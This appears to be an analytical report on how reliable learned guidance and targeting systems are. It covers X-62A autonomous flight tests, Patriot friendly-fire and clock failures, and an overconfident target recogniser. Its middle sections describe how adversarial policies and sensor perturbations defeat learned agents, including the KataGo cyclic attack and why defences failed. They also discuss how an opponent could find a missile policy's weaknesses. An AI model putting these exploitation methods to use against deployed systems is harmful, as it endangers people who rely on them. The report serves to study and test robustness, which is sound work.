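In Have Remy, a 2025 project, Test Pilot School students and engineers from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced research division, trained agents to evade missiles. The fullest account comes from participants who spoke to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more detailed simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight. At least five agents then flew the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights.

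Simple simulators run quickly, so an agent can practise in them many times. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions. Testing in a more detailed simulator can then reveal which agents depend on the simplifications. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the domain randomisation would cover the dynamics of real flight. Neither account names reinforcement learning. It is the most likely method for training on this scale, but agents can also learn from simulated trials through other methods, such as evolutionary search.

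The crew took off manually, then chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet and started the run. The missile was simulated. The crew took back control when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points, which are planned runs from chosen starting conditions.

These runs tested vehicle shift, because the agents had to manoeuvre an actual jet, but they were a much weaker test of sensor shift, because simulated warnings don't necessarily include delays or false alarms. Defense One (2026) reports that the onboard AI "detected the missile", but in these flights it was responding to a simulated signal.

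OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, told reporters that the aircraft responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive". The project published no survival rate to support this as a general claim. The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to find out whether the training method could transfer the agents from simulation to flight, and they all agreed that it had. They said that avoiding every missile was not the goal, and that evasion was impossible in some scenarios.

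### Comparing flight with simulation

The students also gave feedback on monitoring algorithms, which Lockheed Martin says assessed how well the agents' performance in flight matched their performance in simulation. The company says its engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in the simulator, then debug and test an update within hours. It hasn't published how the algorithms work, how large a mismatch they tolerate or their results.

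In principle, engineers can distinguish two kinds of mismatch between simulation and flight. If they replay the recorded flight commands in the simulator and the simulated aircraft follows a different path from the real one, the model of the aircraft or the surrounding air is wrong. If they feed the recorded inputs back into the agent and it issues different commands from those it gave in flight, the cause is probably the software or its timing, provided that the agent doesn't choose its actions partly at random. It is unknown whether either mismatch occurs with Lockheed Martin's algorithms.

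A close match between simulation and flight would show that the simulator had predicted those flights well. The manoeuvres could still be poor, because an agent can fly the same poor manoeuvre in both, and the match would be only indirect evidence about conditions that nobody flew.

The participants reported no measured mismatch, but some of the flying surprised them. Young Wu, a fighter pilot, said the agents mostly behaved as expected but sometimes did things he didn't recognise as traditional missile evasion. Wang recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and, in effect, pushing the stick forward, which left him floating out of his seat. Pushing reverses the lift, so an aircraft banked right turns left. Human pilots rarely turn this way because people tolerate negative g poorly, but an agent has no reason to avoid it unless the developers build that preference into its training.

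The published accounts, including Aerospace America's, don't establish whether the same agent had made this turn in the simulator, although the monitoring data presumably could. If it had, the flight matched the simulation and merely surprised the crew, who couldn't have felt negative g in a simulator on the ground. Otherwise, the turn was a failure of sim-to-real transfer.

### A live target and a real sensor

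In Have Heat, flown in April 2026, an infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 trainer and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A towards the target. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this time the AI locked onto the targets itself.

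Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 27 could be every attempt or only the successful ones. It defines success only as reaching "a tactical intercept position", without specifying a distance, angle or length of time. It also doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin credits Supermassive, the simulation system behind Have Remy, so reinforcement learning is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

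The Air Force's statement confirms that AI agents used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, but gives neither the number of intercepts nor a success rate. Several news outlets repeat the figure of 27 intercepts, but their reports aren't independent evidence for it. The Air Force isn't fully independent either, because its Test Pilot School ran the tests with Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin vice president Ron Fehlen said the flights showed that the company's AI could "effectively and reliably" go from sensor data to action. The Air Force's statement supports "effectively" for at least some attempts, but nobody has published the failure data needed to judge "reliably".

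### How much 27 intercepts can establish

Even if the agent made 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, which is the most favourable reading, the failure rate could be as high as 10.5 per cent. Less favourable readings raise this limit considerably.

| Assumption | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 27 independent attempts, no failures | 10.5 per cent |
| 30 independent attempts, 3 unreported failures | 24 per cent |
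| No failures, but all intercepts in a flight succeed or fail together | 31 per cent |

The last row counts only the eight flights as independent trials. That is too pessimistic, but intercepts on the same flight aren't fully independent, because they share the weather, the sensor's condition and probably the software version. At Have Heat's rate of intercepts per flight, it would take about 90 flights to complete the roughly 300 failure-free intercepts needed to support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

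These bounds apply only to engagements like the ones flown. The T-38 took part in a planned test, and no account reports that its crew tried to escape or mislead the sensor. TWZ notes that operating safely near friendly aircraft is already difficult for an autonomous aircraft, and that engaging an uncooperative hostile one is harder.

New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends tightly controlled tests by arguing that engineers need to isolate one problem at a time. Such tests are good for finding the cause of a fault, but they can overstate how reliable a system will be in use, as happened in the interceptor drone's simulations.

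The X-62A could help close part of this gap. According to DARPA, engineers can program it to handle like various other aircraft. They could train an agent on one set of handling characteristics and fly it with another, which would test vehicle shift in the air with a safety pilot aboard. There is no mention of such a test in the published accounts of Have Remy and Have Heat.

### Why a missile is a harder case

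The X-62A averaged more than three intercepts per flight, and a fighter that reaches the wrong position can turn round and try again. A missile usually gets only one attempt and must be much more accurate. A fighter may be able to threaten its target from anywhere in a large volume of sky, whereas Gaudet's simulated interceptor had to pass within 25 centimetres of its target. An agent could therefore complete every intercept that Have Heat counted even if its estimates of the target's position were too inaccurate for a missile.

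A missile has no equivalent of the safety pilot. If an agent misbehaves on the X-62A, the crew can take over, land and give the engineers a complete record of the fault. Staff at a test range can destroy a missile that strays, which protects people on the ground, but the interception still fails. Designers have to build in any protection before a missile enters service, and that protection has to work within the last seconds of flight.

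In the X-62A dogfights, agents trained by reinforcement learning steered a real aircraft through conventional flight controls. The results therefore apply most closely to missiles in which a learned guidance law works through a conventional autopilot. They provide little evidence about whether a controller that moves the fins itself, like Gaudet's, would transfer to real flight.

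## Opponents that search for a policy's weaknesses

An enemy crew would try to escape an interceptor, and its side might also learn from earlier engagements. An opponent who discovers which conditions a policy handles badly can create them on purpose, so failures that are rare in random tests may become common in use. Bad weather doesn't pose this problem, because gusts don't become more frequent when a policy handles them badly.

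Random tests estimate the average miss rate, in which each condition counts according to how often it comes up. Against an opponent who knows the weak spot, a different number counts:

worst-case miss rate = highest miss rate in any condition that the opponent can bring about

Suppose a policy always misses in one condition, which comes up once in 10,000 random engagements, and never misses otherwise. Its average miss rate is 0.01 per cent, and there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests won't include that condition. An opponent that can create the condition at will can make the policy miss every time. More random tests would improve the estimate of the average miss rate but could easily fail to reveal the condition. Even the unseen manoeuvres in Gaudet's 2026 simulations came from a fixed list, not from a search for the manoeuvres the controller handled worst.

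### An opponent trained against one policy

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to find behaviour that makes a particular policy fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for simulated contests between two robots. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The runner was the victim, or the policy under attack. It had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, meaning practice against earlier versions of its opponent.

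The researchers froze the victim's weights and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim. The blocker was rewarded only for winning. It could play the victim an unlimited number of times but had no access to the victim's weights, a setup known as black-box access. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

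| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Random movements | Under 1 per cent | Not reported |
| No movement at all | Under 1 per cent | Not reported |
| Adversarial policy | 86 per cent | About 1 per cent |

The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time. The blocker therefore won because of what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Seeing the opponent helped the runner against normal blockers but made it far more likely to lose to this one. The interceptor drone's distance estimate probably both helped and harmed it in a similar way.

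The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In a sumo game, a humanoid that falls over loses at once, so the adversary had to stay upright. It beat one victim in 88 per cent of games, but two others in only 62 and 45 per cent, less often than normal opponents beat them. With four-legged robots, its win rate was much lower. Gleave and colleagues link this to the opponent's body controlling fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 for the four-legged robots compared with 24 for the humanoids.

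### What happened inside the victim

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, the numbers a network computes between observation and action. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against a normal opponent and used it to score how typical other activations were. Adversarial policies produced the least typical activations. Other normal opponents produced activations almost as typical as those from new games against the original opponent, except in humanoid sumo.

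The victim's activations had clearly left their usual range, but that alone doesn't explain the defeats. Randomly moving opponents produced activations nearly as unusual as the adversary's, yet won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and in the blocking game. Random and motionless goalkeepers did better in a penalty shoot-out, winning 30 to 50 per cent. Most of these victims could handle strange input but failed on particular kinds of it that the search found and random variation didn't. A developer who tested the runner only against randomly moving blockers would have recorded a success rate above 99 per cent.

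Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from almost 90 per cent to about 10. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, and one trained against both did somewhat worse against normal opponents than before. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They won by tripping the runner, so the retraining may have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

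### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid policies were not especially skilful, so stronger systems might have resisted such attacks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo also learns by self-play. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

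The attackers had more access than in the humanoid games. They couldn't see KataGo's weights, but they had grey-box access, meaning they could run its network on any board position they chose. Their first adversary exploited a scoring rule to beat KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, but a simple rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

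This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, a tactic known as the cyclic attack. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. A high confidence score therefore does not protect against mistakes made by the same network that produces the score.

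More look-ahead helped, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when its opponent examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. An interceptor that needs dozens of commands a second has no time for a comparable search.

Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. A Go expert among the researchers learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 by conventional play in July 2026, he received a two-stone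 head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The gap between the two results is enormous, although it doesn't measure the strategy's exact value because the KataGo versions differed.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it won 47 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

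Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind large language models, in case the old type was the source of the weakness. The 27 per cent figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the research.

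| Victim | Positions examined per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 per cent |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

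No defence in the table stopped a newly trained adversary. The results don't rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. KataGo had received over twice as much defensive training by December 2023 as by May, yet it lost more often, presumably because the attackers had also continued training. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same trick. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attack on the transformer was still a cyclic one. The networks apparently learned to defend against particular rings of stones, whereas people easily recognise a ring of any shape.

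After nine rounds, the defended victim lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. However, an attacker needs only one attack that works, and can choose it after the defence is finished. The adversary that won 42 per cent of games needed about a quarter of the computation spent on its victim.

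They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself may never face certain bad but dangerous strategies. If so, training against varied opponents might help.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Research outside Go has found similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two published defences against its own attacks. One, which manipulates the environment, had no effect. The other, a form of adversarial retraining, worked when a single victim faced a single adversary with strictly opposed interests and the defender already knew the attacker's policy. It failed when the attackers retrained and their number changed. Defenders in war are unlikely to know an attacker's policy in advance.

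The Go program KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence about ordinary play, in which the 2024 transformer was also strong. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark suggests that a leading player still considers the problem unsolved, but it wasn't a controlled test and he didn't specify a version, so it can't establish whether the newest networks are vulnerable.

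### Altering the sensor data

Some attacks change the victim's observations directly, whereas an adversarial policy can change them only by acting in the shared world. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed one faint pattern in advance and added it to every image that a game-playing policy received. Such patterns reduced the policy's performance by up to 100 per cent in three Atari games. The attacker must know the policy's weights (white-box access) and be able to change the policy's inputs.

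Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the difference mathematically. In their model, the true state of the world is s but the policy receives a false state from a permitted set around s, such as all positions within the error of a satellite-navigation receiver. The policy acts on the false state, and the world then changes from the true one. In a contest between two players, by contrast, both see the true state and either can change it. They prove that

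worst-case loss of performance ≤ constant × largest change in the policy's choice of action that a permitted error can cause

The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so the worst-case loss in performance is limited if the policy responds similarly to similar readings. Training for this property made policies considerably more robust in the experiments, whereas adding attacked examples to the training often made learning unstable or helped little. The bound also covers accidental sensor faults, because it holds for any error in the permitted set, whatever its cause. It doesn't cover errors outside that set or an opponent who changes the true state.

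| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid games | The opponent's body | Unlimited practice against the victim |
| Go adversaries | Legal moves | The victim's network, run on any position |
| Go expert | Legal moves | Records of the adversary's games |
| Altered images | The victim's input | The victim's weights |

An opponent would normally need access to a missile's electronics to alter its sensor data directly. Without that access, the opponent can influence the readings only through the seeker, which rules out most of the precise changes that these attacks depend on.

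### From games to missiles

None of these experiments involved a missile, and several of their assumptions fit one badly. An opponent probably won't have the policy or be able to play millions of practice rounds against it. The target has to obey the laws of flight, so it can't adopt a bizarre posture as a simulated humanoid can. A distant target may affect only a few of the policy's inputs, such as the target's direction from the missile and how fast that direction changes, and the experiments on four-legged robots suggest that an attack is harder when the opponent can influence so little. But an opponent in Go can make only one legal move at a time, and KataGo still lost, so limiting an opponent's influence doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. A policy with memory also responds to whole sequences of readings, which gives an opponent more to vary.

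An opponent's lack of access to the original policy may not protect it for long either. The opponent could train against a substitute, as the Go adversary in effect did when it beat programs it had not trained against. Its low win rates against those programs, 6.1 and 3.5 per cent, suggest that an attack transferred automatically would mostly fail. Those programs had been trained very similarly to the adversary's original target, so an attack developed against a guesswork copy of a missile's policy could succeed even less often. The Go expert's success is more worrying, because he needed to understand only the idea of the attack and could adapt it to each program as he played.

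An opponent also does not need millions of trials if the weakness is broad. Suppose targets can behave in 20 distinguishable ways, and a policy always misses against one of them and never against the others. If targets choose at random, about 5 of 100 engagements end in a miss. If the opponent's side tries the options in turn and repeats the first that works, it finds the weakness after 10 or 11 engagements on average, and about 90 of the 100 end in a miss. This assumes the opponent can tell how each engagement ended and the defender does not change the policy.

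The second assumption is realistic. Gleave and colleagues attacked frozen victims because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing keeps the test results valid but also gives an opponent a fixed policy to study.

Classical guidance is also vulnerable to such opponents. An opponent can calculate some weaknesses of proportional navigation from its published equation, without practice engagements, but would have to search for those of a secret network.

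### Learned pursuers against learned evaders

Published tests of learned guidance against a learned evader have used small drones. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained a pursuer and an evader in simulation against populations of opponents, then flew both on real quadcopters without further training.

Gavin and colleagues, who flew their learned interceptors indoors, also compared opponents in simulation. Their learned pursuer caught the agile evader it had trained with more often than any other pursuer did. Its performance fell markedly against simpler evaders with hand-written rules, most of all against one that only hovered. They suggest that it had overfitted to the agile evader. The policy did worse against easier targets because training had rarely included them, much as the humanoid runner lost to a blocker that lay on the floor.

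*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of the training opponents. Pursuers trained against one fixed, hand-written evader caught it reliably, but did much worse against learned evaders and crashed far more often. Pursuers trained by self-play against a range of earlier opponents had less of this problem, which supports the idea that variety helps. Even so, one group of self-play pursuers caught most evaders but was ineffective against one of the learned ones. An evader trained against fixed, hand-written pursuers also escaped from a conventional pursuer most of the time, which shows that learned evaders can exploit classical rules as well.

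These comparisons are milder tests than the attacks on KataGo, because they use evaders from other training runs rather than a new evader trained only to beat the finished pursuer. Any developer with a simulator could run that harder test, and would have the policy and unlimited practice against it, which is far more access than an enemy would have. US weapons policy also calls for testing against adaptive adversaries. If the new evader wins, the developer has found a real weakness, at least in the simulator, but a loss doesn't rule one out, because a better search might still succeed, as happened with KataGo after each repair.

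## What errors outside tested conditions have cost: Patriot and a target recogniser

Failures in air-defence software have killed people even when no opponent was searching for its weaknesses. In 1991, a timing error in the US Army's Patriot missile defence system left a barracks in Saudi Arabia undefended, and 28 soldiers died. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. An experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets harmed nobody, but on one test it was wrong about three times in four while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Neither system used reinforcement learning. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, and the Air Force program learned from sensor data instead of by trial and error. Both systems met conditions that their design or training had not covered, as learned guidance can.

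### A clock error that grew with running time

The Army designed Patriot to protect sites in Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. Crews were meant to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5.

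GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the system kept time. When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and processes only the range gate, a window of sky around that point. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection.

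The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, and it could hold only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each conversion lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, which brings the error to 0.34 seconds. The window moves by

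displacement = clock error × target's speed

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Displacement of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours, when the window had shifted by 50 per cent. After 100 hours, the radar was searching entirely the wrong place.

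The error was harmless in the conditions the designers expected. After four hours of running, with a target at Mach 2, the same arithmetic gives a displacement of about 9 metres. Running for 100 hours instead of four multiplied the clock error by 25, and the Scud's higher speed multiplied the resulting displacement by about three. A test against a Scud-like target soon after a restart would not have revealed the error. The elapsed-time input to the interceptor drone's policy caused a similar problem.

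### A correction that arrived a day late

On 11 February 1991, the Army office responsible for Patriot received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but did not. They assumed that other crews didn't run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

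On 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit an Army barracks, killing 28 people and wounding 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have removed the problem without new software. The Israeli data existed only because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their systems. US commanders had refused to use them, fearing that a recorder might shut Patriot down, so they had no comparable data from their own batteries.

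Accounts differ on why the correction took so long. Army officials told GAO that they needed time to arrange wartime transport. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the delay to specialists who gave the update low priority because they did not expect such long running times. Both may be true, since a low-priority update is likely to wait longer for transport.

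It is also uncertain whether a working battery would have saved the soldiers. The clock error removed the chance of an interception, but the size of that chance remains disputed. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the Army and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent in that war, while congressional investigators later credited Patriot with at most 4 of 47 Scuds.

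### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a nearby Patriot system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

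The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory factors, including the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The definition covered many types from around the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on Iraq's known weapons. Training a guidance policy on a wider range of conditions usually helps, but widening the definition of a threat to cover more missiles also takes in more friendly aircraft.

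Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit warnings did not show. Patriot could also query aircraft with a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The planners had not considered the Patriot positions when they set the Tornado's return route.

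The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British inquiry estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different stages of the engagement, but under either one the crew had little time to question the computer's classification.

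US Central Command emphasised the faulty transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but equipment failures are expected in war, and a narrower definition or a short delay might also have prevented it.

### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was returning to its carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported it as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre plotted it as one. A second battery then also identified it as a missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the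 matching reports made everyone increasingly confident that it was a missile. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's published summary did not explain how the batteries mistook a jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the error to a false missile track caused by radar interference. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The launchers had been on standby as a safeguard, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so returning the launchers to ready status let the system fire without a further command. One of the interceptors found no missile with its own seeker and homed in on the F/A-18.

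The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News quotes a passage of the summary that fits Hawley's version better. According to that passage, the centre ordered the battery to launch status, two missiles launched, and the proper procedures for obtaining that status "were violated". If Hawley is right, nobody deliberately decided to fire.

*Machine Failing* describes how neighbouring Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report only weakly confirmed the first, because the same interference could have misled both. All copies of a learned policy can similarly share a weakness.

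| Type of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Definition of a threat too broad | False missile track, according to Hawley |
| Identification equipment | Transponder fault and missing codes | None named in press reports of the summary |
| Procedure | Poor communications and route planning | Launchers made ready while in automatic mode |
| Crew trust | Training to fire early and trust the system | Growing confidence as reports agreed |

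### A high error rate per shot from a low error rate per flight

In 2003, Patriot did the main job the Army wanted from it, which was to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same period, and the Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation better suited to heavy missile attacks than to these conditions.

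US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500 (0.005 per cent). Those shootdowns were 2 of the units' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles so heavily that even a very low error rate per flight meant a large share of engagements were mistakes. At that per-flight rate, an exercise with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing such an error. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was lower still.

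According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot used similar logic in crowded airspace, where Hawley considers it brittle because it handled ambiguous cases poorly.

The crews' training had also become narrower. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised training in "rote drills". The people who were supposed to catch the computer's mistakes in unusual situations had therefore had little practice in handling them.

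Before the 2003 war, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the problem fully nor told trainers about it. Training exercises had also shown that the encrypted identification system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. At Dhahran, a crew ran Patriot under conditions its designers had not expected, whereas in 2003 the Army sent it to war with some faults that tests had already revealed. More testing would therefore not be enough unless someone also acted on the results.

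### What the recogniser's 90 per cent measured

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the experimental target recogniser in 2021, in remarks Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down for several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

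The 90 per cent figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured accuracy. At that level of confidence, about 10 answers in 100 should have been wrong, but about 75 were. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data, because the Air Force had supplied the wrong kind.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two tests, although Defense One calls the change a subtle tweak. The result is therefore weak evidence that the program was brittle, and it can't show which change lowered the accuracy. It is better evidence of misplaced confidence, though Simpson's account omits the number of images, the exact score for the first view and the definition of a correct answer. Air Force Times describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only an experiment.

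Air Force Times also gives figures for Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in images. Overall, Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or other adverse conditions. These figures, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, suggest that large drops in accuracy are not limited to the experimental program, but they don't show whether Maven's confidence also fell.

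### Why confidence may not fall with accuracy

Simpson did not explain how the program calculated its confidence. In a common method, a network gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose there are only two labels, "missile" and "lorry", with scores of 2.2 and 0. Since e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1, the confidence in "missile" is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or about 90 per cent. The formula compares the labels with each other and has no term for how closely the image resembles those used in training.

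A lorry with a long load, seen from directly above, might produce the same two scores as a missile seen from the side. The network would then report 90 per cent confidence for both. Developers can check whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, but the result, like a hit rate, applies only to the kind of images they tested. On a new kind, the confidence may fall, stay the same or rise. The Go program KataGo similarly predicted a win with high confidence in games that it was about to lose.

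Patriot's operators also grew more confident while they were wrong, though they weren't using a score of this kind. In both cases, the confidence came from evidence that looked familiar and contained no sign that conditions had changed.

### From a wrong answer to a death

The recogniser's errors did no damage because no weapon acted on them. Patriot's classifications led to a launch within a minute, which left little time to gather other evidence.

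A launch was also almost irreversible. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army inquiry concluded that the officer at the command centre had enough information to stop the missiles fired at the F/A-18, though Hawley considers this hindsight. NBC News cites the pilot's father as saying that the missiles destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch, and an abort command is of little use unless someone realises in that time that the classification was wrong.

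Patriot's reputation made such doubts less likely. Hawley writes that the Army's pride in the system's performance in 1991 led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot had earned its reputation against ballistic missiles. Even intercepting all nine missiles in 2003 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, and would provide no evidence about whether the system could tell an aircraft from a missile.

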